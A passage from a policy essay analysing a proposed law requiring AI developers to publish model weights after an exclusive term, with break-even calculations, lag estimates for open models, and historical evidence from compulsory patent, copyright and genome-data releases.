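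Copyright offers the least help with safety. When a novel's copyright expires, no official has to consider how readers might use the book. Patent law and drug regulation do have exceptions. The US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it would endanger national security. The US drug regulator won't approve generic copies of a medicine that the original maker withdrew because it was unsafe, even if every exclusive right has expired. A release law would need a similar power to stop the trustee from publishing the weights on the due date, and someone would have to test the model before then.

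## Whether developers would still pay to train models

The deposit rule doesn't set the length of the exclusive term, and if the term is too short, developers might not train models for the trustee to release. Training a frontier model can cost billions of dollars. If every hosting company could sell the model from its first day, competition would push the price down towards the cost of running the chips, leaving little to cover the cost of training.

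The economist William Nordhaus worked out the trade-off for patents in *Invention, Growth, and Welfare* (1969). A longer patent raises the reward for inventing, so firms do more research. But users then pay a monopoly price for longer on every invention, including the ones firms would have made for a smaller reward. Each added year adds less incentive than the last, while users keep paying the monopoly price, so the best term is finite. The same reasoning applies to weights, though a language model loses its value in months and a good drug can keep its value for decades.

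### The shortest term that pays for a model

Suppose a new model's gross profit (its revenue minus the cost of running it) is *m* a month at launch. The profit then shrinks at a rate *k* each month as customers move to newer models. If the developer kept the weights secret forever, it would earn *m/k* in total.

Now suppose a law requires release after *T* months. At that point a fraction e^(−kT) of the lifetime profit is still to come. The developer keeps a share *s* of it, from customers who stay for the hosting and support or because they trust the company, and loses the rest. It recovers a training cost of *C* if

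(m/k)(1 − (1 − s)e^(−kT)) ≥ C.

Rearranging this gives the shortest term that covers the cost:

T = (1/k) × ln[(1 − s) ÷ (1 − kC/m)].

Suppose the model earns a profit of $150 million a month at launch, *k* is 0.1, so that profit halves about every seven months, and training costs $1 billion. Lifetime profit would be $1.5 billion if the weights were never released. To recover the training cost, the developer needs 11 months of exclusivity if it keeps none of its profit after release, or 8.8 months if it keeps a fifth.

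| Exclusive term | Developer's total gross profit (s = 0.2) | Share of lifetime value still to come at release |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | 100% |
| 6 months | $841 million | 55% |
| 12 months | $1,139 million | 30% |
| 24 months | $1,391 million | 9% |
| Permanent | $1,500 million | Never released |

The diminishing returns that Nordhaus described for longer terms set in quickly here. Lengthening the term from one year to two adds $253 million to the developer's profit, and all later years combined add only $109 million. After five years, the term in Stallman's escrow proposal, about 0.25% of the model's commercial value would remain. If the term were as long as copyright, the model would be worthless by the time it was released, except perhaps for historical research.

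The shortest workable term depends heavily on the cost of training and the speed of decay. This table gives that term in months, still assuming $150 million a month at launch and that a fifth of the value survives release.

| Training cost | k = 0.05 | k = 0.10 | k = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | None needed | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| $750 million | 1.3 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| $1 billion | 3.6 | 8.8 | No term is long enough |
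| $1.25 billion | 6.3 | 15.7 | No term is long enough |

Where no exclusive term is long enough for the developer to recover its costs, the model would at best break even without any release rule, so the rule isn't the main problem. The table also shows that the faster models go out of date, the longer the developer needs to keep one exclusive. This is awkward for legislators, because the public then gets a model that is closer to worthless when the term ends.

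Failed projects also lengthen the term developers need. If one training project in five produces nothing sellable, each success has to repay $1.25 billion, and the term rises from 8.8 months to 15.7. If one in three fails, each success has to repay $1.5 billion, which even permanent secrecy would only just cover. A legislator who based the term on the cost of training one successful model would therefore set it too short. Investors also want a return on the money they have tied up. Discounting future profits at 1% a month raises the 8.8 months to 10.

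### What one real company earned

OpenAI's finances give a rough idea of realistic numbers. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had revenue of about $6 billion between August and December 2025, the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. The computing to serve customers cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's base model within three months.

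Sevilla and colleagues don't estimate how fast GPT-5's profit would have decayed if OpenAI had kept selling it without launching a successor. If profit had fallen by 10% a month, the $2 billion from the first four months would imply a lifetime total of about $6.1 billion. OpenAI would then have needed about 15 months of exclusivity to recover the $5 billion, assuming it kept a fifth of its subsequent profit after releasing the weights. If profit had fallen by 15% a month, the lifetime total would have been $4.4 billion, and OpenAI could not have recovered the $5 billion with any length of exclusivity.

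These figures are crude. They cover all of OpenAI's products, and its revenue was growing quickly at the time. Some of the $5 billion paid for research that later models will use, and the total leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 depended on. But Sevilla and colleagues estimate that, after salaries and marketing, OpenAI roughly broke even on running its models before counting any research costs. OpenAI therefore trained a model that, on that measure, could never have paid for itself.

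It could do so because investors were paying for growth and expected later models to earn far more. A release rule would therefore affect training mainly by changing what investors expect future models to earn. With the illustrative figures, a one-year term reduces every model's lifetime gross profit by 24%, and a two-year term reduces it by 7%. Investors might accept a 7% loss in a business whose revenue triples every year, but a 24% loss would probably make some projects unattractive, especially the riskiest.

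Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* summarises a more optimistic account of the industry's losses, from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In this account, each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company looks unprofitable because it is already paying for a bigger successor. If that is right, a term of 4.7 months would let each model break even, assuming the same decay rate and the same fifth surviving. But a company that relied on each model's profit to fund the next would need 11.6 months if the next model cost 50% more.

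More recent figures suggest that a leading closed laboratory could absorb some loss. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's October 2026 filing for its share sale shows a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and $131 billion on hand. Anthropic had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. It depends on future revenue to meet commitments of that size, so a rule that lowered prices a year after each launch would worry its creditors long before it ran out of cash.

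### How far behind open models are

Open rivals already limit what exclusivity is worth, and how much they limit it depends on how far they lag behind.

The newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major open model, Raschka counted the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on a common index to when the open model's weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, was 64 days behind. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, 175. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

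Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag on Epoch's own capability index has averaged four months since January 2026, slightly longer than in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete. In August, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated about six months in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* and thought the gap had held steady for several years.

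The lag also depends on the kind of work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in hacking and security skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that involves assembling IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train models to answer questions they have seen, so the public tests probably understate the lag.

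The formula can also be applied to these lags. Suppose a perfect open substitute appeared four months after the illustrative model's launch and took the same four-fifths of its remaining profit that a compulsory release would. Even without a mandate, the developer would earn only $696 million in all and lose money on its $1 billion investment. A mandate with a term longer than four months would cost it nothing more, because the open substitute would already have taken the profit that the release would take.

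Closed developers keep investing, so customers evidently don't regard open models as perfect substitutes. Mozilla found that the best open model was three index points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, and many customers still paid the full price. Some need the extra points for their hardest tasks. Others pay for reliability, for tools that work with the model, or to avoid the trouble of switching. Open rivals already cause part of the 10% monthly decay in the example, so counting them again exaggerates the loss.

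The comparison still suggests that a mandate would struggle both to give the public something new and to let developers recover their costs. If the developer in the example had to release its model three months after launch, the public would get something it didn't have, but the developer would earn only $611 million from selling the model before and after the release. A release after nine months would let the developer break even, but on most measures better open models would already be available. A release could meet both goals only where open models are more than about nine months behind. The lag in cyber skills is shorter, at six to seven months, and only the estimate from private benchmarks, eight to ten months, extends past nine.

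This weakens the case for a mandate as a way to give the public better models, although researchers might still use a released model to study how a particular company's products behave. A mandate might also insure against companies ending voluntary releases. The lag is only a few months because a handful of companies choose to publish their weights, and if they stopped, a compulsory release after nine months or a year would be much more valuable.

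### Formal models of openness rules

The formula leaves out how a company would change its prices and products in response to a rule. Economists have begun to model such responses. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider a developer whose customer, such as a coding-tool company, adapts the developer's model for its own users. A rival developer arrives in the second of two periods.

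In the first period the developer chooses a high or a low fee and decides how much to disclose. Disclosure, which includes weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, makes the model cheaper for the customer to adapt, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt later. Meanwhile, the customer gains experience that is useful only with the developer's model. In the second period the customer stays with the developer if this experience saves it at least as much as the published knowledge would save it on the rival's model.

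If experience matters little, the developer expects to lose the customer, so it discloses everything and charges the high fee until then. If experience matters more, the developer still charges the high fee but restricts disclosure to keep the customer. If experience matters a great deal, the developer charges the low fee, which encourages heavy use and makes it harder for the customer to leave.

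A law requiring full openness changes nothing for a developer that already discloses everything, and it improves welfare where the developer had been restricting disclosure at the high fee. But a developer that had been charging the low fee raises it, because it can no longer keep the customer and so has no reason to charge less. The customer may then invest less in adapting the model, even though adapting it has become easier. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early loss exceeds the later gain from a more adaptable rival.

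In their illustrative example, the parameter for the value of experience can run from 0 to about 0.267. The developer picks the low fee only above 0.237, and the mandate reduces welfare only above about 0.257. At 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 per unit of use, the customer's effort falls by 42% in the first period and rises by 4% in the second, and total welfare falls by 3%. The trap therefore occurs in this example, but only within a narrow range of values. It can disappear if some of the customer's experience carries over to the rival's model.

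Two assumptions limit how far this analysis applies to a release mandate. It assumes the quality of the underlying model is fixed, so it can't show whether anyone would pay to train the model. It also assumes the developer is the only seller of its model in the first period, even when the model is fully open. But a developer facing competing hosts, as Moonshot did from the day it published Kimi K3, could hardly respond to compulsory publication by quintupling its price.

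*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines a penalty rather than an outright requirement. A regulator sets a minimum level of openness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fixed penalty for developers that fall short. The developer of a general model then decides how open to be, and a specialist company decides how much to improve the model for a particular use. The two negotiate how to share the revenue. An open developer earns less from the specialist but gains in reputation and saves on hosting.

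If the threshold is high and the penalty modest, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. Everyone is then worse off than without the rule, because the penalty hasn't made the model more open. If both are very high, the developer withholds the model from the market. Between these two cases, the rule can work. With a weak model, it can even leave both companies better off, since the specialist's improvements raise the revenue they share. With a strong model, which would earn plenty if kept closed, more openness mostly moves money from the developer to the specialist.

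The withholding result depends heavily on the assumed cost of opening a model. Qiu and colleagues include work such as documentation and safety management in this cost, which rises with the model's performance. For a model of performance 1, which would earn revenue of 1 without any improvement, full openness costs 1. If reputation is worth 15% of revenue, the developer gets back only about 0.22 and would rather not release the model at all. Real companies spend far less than a product's whole revenue on publishing it. The danger of a fixed fine seems more realistic, because a company earning billions from a closed model could pay the fine and keep the model closed. Like Xu's team, Qiu and colleagues assume that the developer has already trained the model.

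### Keeping models off the market

Once a developer has trained a model, it has already spent the training money, whether or not it launches. In the illustrative case, launching still brings in $1.1 billion under a one-year rule and $300 million under immediate release. A profit-seeking developer would therefore withhold a finished model only if publishing the weights damaged something else worth more than that revenue.

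A developer might gain more from using a model in its own research than from selling it, particularly if selling it meant handing it to every rival soon afterwards. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. A shorter term before the weights had to be published would strengthen the incentive to keep models private, because rivals would get a model closer to the frontier. If developers did keep them private, the public would lose access to the models as well as the weights. Raschka points out that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier, so outsiders could find it hard to tell whether a rule had made the practice more common.

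Delaying a launch would make little sense if the term starts at launch. After a month's delay, the developer would still get a full year of exclusivity, but the model would be a month closer to obsolescence. In the example, that costs about 9.5% of its value, or $108 million. It would be more profitable to sell the model privately to a few large customers as a preview and start the official term months later. The deposit rule would prevent this as long as its starting point, the first customer's access, included private sales.

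A developer could also stop selling access to its model and sell finished work instead, such as completed tax returns, tested software or candidate drugs. Its customers would no longer send the model requests, so a duty that covered only models answering customers' requests wouldn't apply. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an essay from the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, predicts that dominant laboratories will move into their customers' businesses anyway, because more of the profit is there. Avoiding a release rule would be another reason for them to do so.

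It is less clear whether that would hurt users. Xu and colleagues also model a merger between the developer and the company that builds on its model. Merging removes the fee between them, which encourages more adaptation, but it ties the product to one model even when a rival's would be better. Consumers gain if experience with that model is valuable enough, but can otherwise lose. Legislators could close the gap by covering every model a company uses to make money, but the duty would then also apply to a bank's fraud detector and a search engine's ranking system, which nobody intended to publish.

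A developer could also leave a country that imposed the rule. Weights published in one country are soon available everywhere, so a developer that complied would lose part of its worldwide profit, while one that left would lose only that country's customers. On the illustrative figures, a developer would leave a country that supplied less than 24% of its gross profit if the term were one year, or less than 7% if it were two. A small country acting alone could probably enforce only a term so long that the models would be of little use by the time they were released.

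### Who pays for open models now

The strongest objection to relying on openness is that somebody still has to pay for training. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell computer scientist who also works for Google DeepMind, raises it in a July 2026 essay, *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Volunteers built much of the world's open-source software by giving their time, but training a model also takes more chips and electricity than any volunteer could donate. Artzi (2026) asks where that money will come from. If the makers of open models have been distilling closed ones, as their American rivals allege, they have been relying on research that the closed companies paid for. In that case, a mandate that reduced spending on frontier models would slow open models too.

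The usual reply is that developers can still make money after publishing a model. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and also sells access to them through its cloud service, and IBM does the same with its Granite models. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models. Amazon, which published Ergo, rents out servers. For these companies, a free model is a complement, a product that raises demand for something else they sell.

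Hosting open models is a large business. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service had handled in late March. But the companies that trained those models may see little of the money. Foundation Capital argues that when an American laboratory publishes its weights, the profit from running the model goes to its host, the profit from products goes to the companies that build them, and the laboratory gets only goodwill. The firm invests in startups that benefit from cheap models, so it is conceding a weakness in its own side's case.

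Nobody has published a good estimate of *s*, the share of a model's value that its developer keeps after release. In the example, *s* would have to be at least two-thirds for a developer that published immediately to recover its training costs. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days after putting the model on sale on 23 October, but this doesn't show that the share would be high under a mandate. K3's licence makes large hosts reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, and a mandate that let anyone sell access to a model would remove that bargaining power. Chinese developers also give up less by publishing. According to Foundation Capital, they earn little from selling access at home and struggle to win Western business customers, and open weights are one of their few ways to reach those customers. Artzi suspects that Chinese industrial policy also covers some of the cost, though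 he stresses that outsiders can't tell how much.

Companies that publish model weights for commercial reasons can stop for the same reasons. Tan and colleagues warned of this in 2025, when one of Meta's small Llama models had 6 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, compared with 900,000 for the Pythia models from the non-profit EleutherAI. In April 2026 Meta launched its Muse Spark model without downloadable weights. A mandate would prevent such reversals, but it would also change which companies find training worthwhile. Those with a cloud, chip or advertising business could keep publishing models to support their other products. Companies that sell only models would be the most exposed, so the rule could leave AI development in the hands of the largest technology firms, even though many supporters favour it because it would spread power.

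Public money could fill some of the gap. Foundation Capital proposes $10 billion a year for five years, divided among ten groups of universities, and accepts that $1 billion a year each wouldn't keep any of them at the frontier. A government could instead pay developers to publish sooner. In the illustrative case, a developer that published at launch would earn $300 million on a $1 billion model, so a payment of $700 million would cover its loss, and $10 billion a year would cover about fourteen models. For a model with GPT-5's estimated finances, at 10% decay, the payment would be about $3.8 billion, and the same budget would cover two.

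Tan and colleagues favour subsidising the use of models as part of a wider public programme, but a small subsidy could leave customers worse off. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, subsidising each use can lead the developer to abandon its low fee and raise the price by more than the subsidy. This can happen only while the developer controls the price. If the weights are public and several hosts compete to run the model, more of the subsidy should reach users.

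## What past compulsory releases of knowledge did to innovation

No AI developer has yet had to respond to a release mandate, but governments have forced owners of other valuable knowledge to share it, and economists have measured what followed. A forced release should lead to more follow-on innovation, because other people can build on the knowledge. But firms that expect to lose exclusive control of what they produce may invest less in the first place, which leaves less to release.

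Most of the well-studied releases were surprises. A war or a lawsuit opened some patents or books and left similar ones closed, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after. These natural experiments are a good way to measure follow-on work, but researchers can learn little from them about how expecting a release affects investment, because the owners had done the work years earlier without knowing it would be released.

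### How much follow-on work increased

In 1949 the US government sued to split up the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephone services and made over 90% of its telephone equipment. The case ended in January 1956 with a settlement called a consent decree. Bell stayed intact but had to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3% of all American patents in force, free of charge to almost anyone who asked. The decree also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications.

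Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured follow-on work by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. Inventors who build on an earlier patent must cite it, even when it is free to use. The team matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others that had the same publication year, technical class and number of citations up to 1949. Both groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. In 1955, when the terms of the settlement were becoming known, companies began to cite Bell's patents more often than the matched patents. The gap closed in 1960, by which time the average Bell patent in the sample had expired.

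Over those six years, citations to Bell's patents were 17% higher than they would otherwise have been. The absolute increase was small, about 0.02 citations a year on top of the 0.115 that an average patent of this age would have received. Across all 7,820 patents, that was some 940 extra citations over the six years. The decree is probably the cause, because citations didn't rise among General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had access to Bell's patents and were left out of the free licensing.

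An earlier release involved the patents of German chemical firms, which dominated the industry before the First World War. The United States confiscated all enemy-owned patents in 1918 and began licensing them to American firms in 1919. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) compares 336 narrow fields of chemistry in which American firms took at least one licence with about 6,900 in which they took none. After the war, American inventors obtained 20 to 25% more patents in the licensed fields. French inventors, who couldn't use the programme, showed no such increase.

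American firms chose which patents to license, and they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To test for this, Moser and Voena used the number of confiscated patents available in each field, which the firms didn't choose. The estimated effect was somewhat larger this way, so the firms' choices don't seem to explain the result.

During the Second World War, in 1942, the US government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books. The licences lasted six months, after which the government could license the same book again, according to a Cato Institute brief by the economists Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser. The average price of the books fell by 25%.

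*Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2021) found that the cheaper books led to more new research. The data cover English-language citations from 1920 to 1970 of 283 chemistry and mathematics books (NBER, *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science*, 2018). Swiss books in the same fields were the comparison group. Citations rose by 67%, according to the two economists' own summary, quoted in Boing Boing (2018). That figure isn't directly comparable with Bell's 17%, because citing a book in an article takes much less work than inventing something patentable.

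The size of the effect also varies a good deal elsewhere. Watzinger and colleagues cite a study by Galasso and Schankerman that found citations of a patent rose by 50% after a court declared it invalid. That figure may overstate the effect for patents in general, because owners and challengers tend to go to court over important ones.

### Who benefited

After the decree, small newcomers gained most from Bell's patents. Companies and individual inventors with few patents and a short history cited them 32% more, compared with 6% more for everyone else. Bell had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6% of sales and had preferred to swap licences, which was difficult for an inventor with no patents to license in return.

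The reprinted books reached poorer institutions in a similar way. Biasi and Moser used library records to follow the books across the United States and found that citations increased most in places that had gained a copy. New doctorates and patents that drew on the books also increased most in those places. According to an earlier abstract of the study, the benefits were particularly strong in mathematics, which depends more on people than on equipment. A cheaper book is less help to a chemist who also needs a laboratory to start work.

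Published weights are more like the chemistry books, because users need servers as well as the files. They can rent the servers, so they face a lower obstacle than a chemist who needed a whole laboratory, but the expense would still limit research that requires retraining a large model or running it many thousands of times.

Opening Bell's patents did almost nothing for telephone equipment, the industry it was supposed to help. About 42% of the patents were most useful in that industry, yet nearly all the extra citations came from other fields, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and cars. Watzinger and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the published 2020 version of their study. Bell's local telephone companies kept buying from Bell's own factories and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival could use Bell's technology for free but had nobody to sell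 to.

A release mandate could fail in the same way if a developer also controls how products reach customers. Suppose a company builds its model into the phones and office software it sells. Publishing the weights would let a rival offer the same model, but the rival would still need permission to put its assistant on those phones. The release would do more good in markets the company doesn't serve, such as a specialised tool for translators or a model that a hospital runs itself. To open the company's main market to competition, the government would also have to make it accept rival products.

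### What a licence leaves out

The German chemical patents were already public documents, so the licences gave American firms permission to use them but no practical help. Most firms took their licences between 1919 and 1922, but the increase in American patents became statistically clear only in 1927 and reached its full size after 1931.

The patents also left out information that American firms needed. An account that Moser and Voena quote calls them "marvels of obfuscation". In its patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, BASF gave the temperatures and pressures in detail but avoided describing the catalyst. American firms took nearly a decade to reproduce the process. DuPont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's machinery as well as its patents, but the German supervisors had been jailed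 or deported, and nobody left knew how to run the machines.

Bell's handling of the transistor shows how much difference instruction may make. Bell decided to license the transistor widely while the lawsuit was still pending. In April 1952 it invited over 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day symposium that included a visit to its transistor factory. Thirty companies then paid a $25,000 advance for a licence. From 1953, citations of the transistor patents rose by 52% compared with similar patents.

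Citations to the transistor patents didn't jump again in 1956, when the licences became free. Watzinger and colleagues infer that the last price cut made little difference, though Bell had already lowered its royalty from 5% to 2% in 1953. They also warn that the 52% figure may overstate the effect of licensing, since citations to an invention as important as the transistor might have grown faster than those in any comparison group anyway.

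Weights avoid most of these delays because they are the finished product, which is why hosts could sell access to Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. However, a company that can run a model can't necessarily train the next one. Licences that DuPont held itself raised its patenting about four times as much as licences held by other firms did, which suggests that firms learned largely by making the products themselves. A company that merely hosts a published model will learn little about training. One that fine-tunes the model will learn more, but it may still not know how the developer chose the data or recovered from failed runs. Weights alone may therefore not be enough if legislators want to create new frontier developers as well as new users.

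### A two-year head start in genetics

The sequencing of the human genome is the closest precedent for a delayed release. As NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* recounts, the public Human Genome Project and a private firm, Celera, both worked on it in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The public project gave its data away, while Celera sold access under contracts that restricted how customers could use the data. A gene that Celera sequenced first stayed under those terms for up to two years, until the public project sequenced it again.

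Like model weights, Celera's genome data consisted of valuable digital files. Celera's exclusivity ended when the data was about two years old, as a model's would under a two-year term, but a competitor's work ended it rather than a legal deadline.

In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30%, compared with if the genes had always been public. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, plausibly because scientists build on each other's results, so genes that attracted early research kept attracting more.

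If models work the same way, two years of secrecy would prevent more than two years' worth of research. Programmers write tools for the models they can get, and researchers prefer a model that others have already studied. By the time a closed model's term ended, they might see little reason to switch to it.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller total loss. Some scientists who avoided Celera's genes probably studied public ones instead, so genetics as a whole may have lost less than 20 to 30%. Researchers who can't get a closed model's weights can also use an open model, which is a closer substitute than one gene is for another. A scientist studying a particular inherited disease needs the gene that causes it, but someone studying how language models store facts can choose among many models. The loss would be greatest in research on the closed model itself, such as whether a widely used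 product treats some users unfairly.

By contrast, Sampat and Williams (2019) concluded in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on work. They linked successful and unsuccessful patent applications to later research and commercial investment in the same genes. Patented genes already looked more valuable before they were patented, so simply comparing them with other genes would have been misleading. Sampat and Williams addressed this problem in two ways.

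The contrast may be due to disclosure. An applicant for a gene patent had to publish the sequence, so other scientists could at least read it, while Celera restricted access to its sequence data. The two studies cover different genes and use different methods, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. But if disclosure is the reason, publishing secret weights should do more for research than freeing the same number of published patents, because customers of a closed model can't inspect the weights on any terms.

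### What happened to the owners' research

Bell's own research remained strong after the decree. The company cited its own patents less, but this drop was smaller than the increase in citations by others. Its total number of new patents was slightly lower than its previous share of each field would have predicted. The staff of Bell Labs, its research arm, grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960.

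Bell had unusual reasons to keep innovating. Regulators set its prices to allow a given return on its investment, so it depended less than other companies on beating its competitors. The decree also let it charge reasonable royalties on any patent published after January 1956. Investors seem to have been relieved. Shares in AT&T, Bell's parent company, gained about 11% relative to other large companies in early 1954, when executives and the Attorney General were discussing a settlement that would avoid a break-up.

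The German chemical firms had fewer advantages, because Germany had lost the First World War and they had lost their American patents. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2015) examined 79,591 chemical patents issued in Germany from applications filed between 1900 and 1930. After 1918, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in fields where the United States had licensed their patents than in other fields, an increase of 28% on the pre-1918 average.

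Some of the new patents were probably defensive and of little value. German inventors had to pay rising annual fees to keep a patent in force, so the team also counted only patents that owners had kept up for at least five years. The increase then fell to 17%. Patenting in the licensed fields may have been growing slightly faster even before 1918, which would make both figures too high. But American firms mostly licensed patents in dyes, explosives and other fields that had too many factories after the war, which would make them too low.

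Baten and colleagues attribute the increase partly to competition. The increase was largest in fields that had previously had little competition, and new inventors also entered the licensed fields. In the published version, they describe the effect of compulsory licensing as ambiguous in theory, because more competition can push a firm to innovate while lower expected returns discourage it.

Compulsory release of weights would take more from a frontier developer than the German firms lost, though the developer might still react as they did and work harder on its next model once rivals had the last one. The German firms lost only their American rights, and only once. They kept their patents at home and could take out new ones in the United States, where they were patenting heavily again by 1925. A developer whose weights became public would lose exclusive control of the model everywhere, and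 under a permanent rule it would expect to lose the next one too.

### Investment under a permanent rule

Watzinger and colleagues use a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu and Ufuk Akcigit to explain the difference between a single release and a permanent rule. In that model, the government makes every company license all its present and future patents. Firms that are behind catch up, so more races are close, and firms in close races spend more on research. But the winner keeps its lead for a shorter time, so winning is worth less. The Bell decree had almost only the first effect, because it applied to one company and the start-ups that used Bell's technology could still patent what they invented with it. A general release mandate would have both effects, because a start-up that built a better AI model would have to publish that too.

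Watzinger and colleagues say they cannot determine how much patents encouraged Bell to invent. Bell's research did not decline, but they write, "It would be surprising if this was the norm." They do have evidence that Bell, once it knew a decree was coming, delayed its pending applications at the patent office from early 1955, because patents published before the decree would be free and later ones could earn royalties. Bell also moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter. AI developers could respond to a release rule in similar ways.

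The introduction of copyright in parts of Italy offers evidence on how exclusivity affects the amount people create. Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to Lombardy and Venetia around 1800, while other Italian states remained without it. Before that, a composer was paid for a new opera's first production, and theatres elsewhere could stage the work from a copied score without paying again. Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyrights and Creativity*, compared how opera production changed in states with and without copyright. They found that copyright significantly increased the number of new operas and improved their quality, measured by immediate success and by how long they stayed in performance. NBER's *Copyright and Creativity* (2020) attributes the increase to the higher financial returns to composing.

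This is evidence against requiring release on the first day, which would put a developer in roughly the position of an opera composer without copyright. It gives little indication of whether one year of exclusivity is enough or three are needed, because French copyright at the time lasted for the composer's life plus ten years, while Italy's states without copyright offered nothing. Models also cost vastly more than operas, so the promise of payment probably matters more to whoever funds them. But a successful opera could earn money for decades, whereas a short term of exclusivity would cover most of a model's commercial life.

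Some composers may also have moved their premieres from states without copyright to Milan or Venice, in which case copyright gave Italy as a whole fewer additional operas than the comparison suggests.

Since no study measures both effects of a release rule, the best that is possible is to ask how large a fall in investment would cancel out the gain in follow-on work. Suppose that opening a model increases follow-on work by 20%, roughly in line with the patent studies. Under a one-year term, with the illustrative decay rate used earlier, about 30% of the model's useful life remains at release. If follow-on work fades at the same rate as sales, the gain over the whole life of the model is

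0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06,

or 6%. The rule would then break even if developers trained about 5.7% fewer models, since 0.943 × 1.06 ≈ 1. In the earlier example, this term cut lifetime profit by 24%, so the rule increases follow-on work only if a cut of that size makes developers train less than 5.7% fewer models. With the 67% increase from the science books, they could train up to 17% fewer.

A longer term doesn't improve this trade-off much. After two years the gain is 1.8% and the loss of profit is 7%, so both shrink by about the same proportion. The calculation also favors the mandate by ignoring everyone who would simply have used the models that developers no longer trained. But it leaves out any benefit from lower prices and from the extra effort that competition seems to have produced in Germany.

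### How closely the cases resemble model weights

| What became open | Was it secret before? | Age at release | What users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's patents | No | About 13 years on average in the main sample | Engineers and a workshop or factory |
| Transistor patents | No, but much of the know-how was | One or two years for the main patents | A specialised factory, with some teaching from Bell |
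| German chemical patents | No, but much of the know-how was | Up to 17 years | Skilled chemists and a chemical plant |
| German science books | No, only expensive | Varied | A library, and a laboratory for much of chemistry |
| Celera's gene data | Partly: customers had access | Up to two years | A biology laboratory |
| Weights under a release mandate | Yes | The length of the term | Servers, which users can rent |

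The biggest difference between model weights and Bell's patents is how long they stay useful. Few people will want a thirteen-year-old language model, whereas companies still found uses for Bell inventions that were more than a decade old. The decree's benefits also outlasted the patents. In technical fields that contained a Bell patent, other companies' patenting rose by about 25% in the first few years compared with similar fields, and it kept rising after 1960.

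The German patents suggest that newer knowledge is worth considerably more, even in a slower industry. Moser and Voena estimate that a licence for a brand-new patent added between 0.10 and 0.17 American patents a year in its field, while a licence for one about to expire added at most 0.01. A mandate with a long exclusive term would therefore produce much less follow-on work than its supporters might expect from these studies.

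Publishing weights could help innovation more than opening patents and books did, because it would give outsiders something they had never been able to examine. Anyone could already read the patents and buy the books, so opening them removed only a legal or financial obstacle. Celera's data are the closest match to weights in both secrecy and age, so the 20 to 30% loss that Williams found is a better starting point than the 17% gain from opening Bell's patents. The effect of publishing weights could still be smaller, because open models are now only a few months behind closed ones, and geneticists had no equivalent.

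Voluntary releases of weights provide more direct evidence, but it is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Researchers used Meta's LLaMA models for safety studies, which shows that they wanted open weights, but it is unclear how many of those studies they would have done with a different model if LLaMA had not been released.

A stronger test would follow Williams and compare research on similar models before and after the weights of one became public. The comparison would be biased if developers tend to publish the models that researchers already find interesting. The LLaMA leak avoids part of this problem because Meta didn't choose it, but it could show only the effect of extending access beyond the researchers Meta had approved.

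## Whether governments have the legal power

The US government opened German patents and books under wartime powers, and Bell opened its patents to settle a lawsuit. A peacetime law requiring every AI developer to publish its weights could not rely on wartime powers or a settlement, and developers would challenge it in court.

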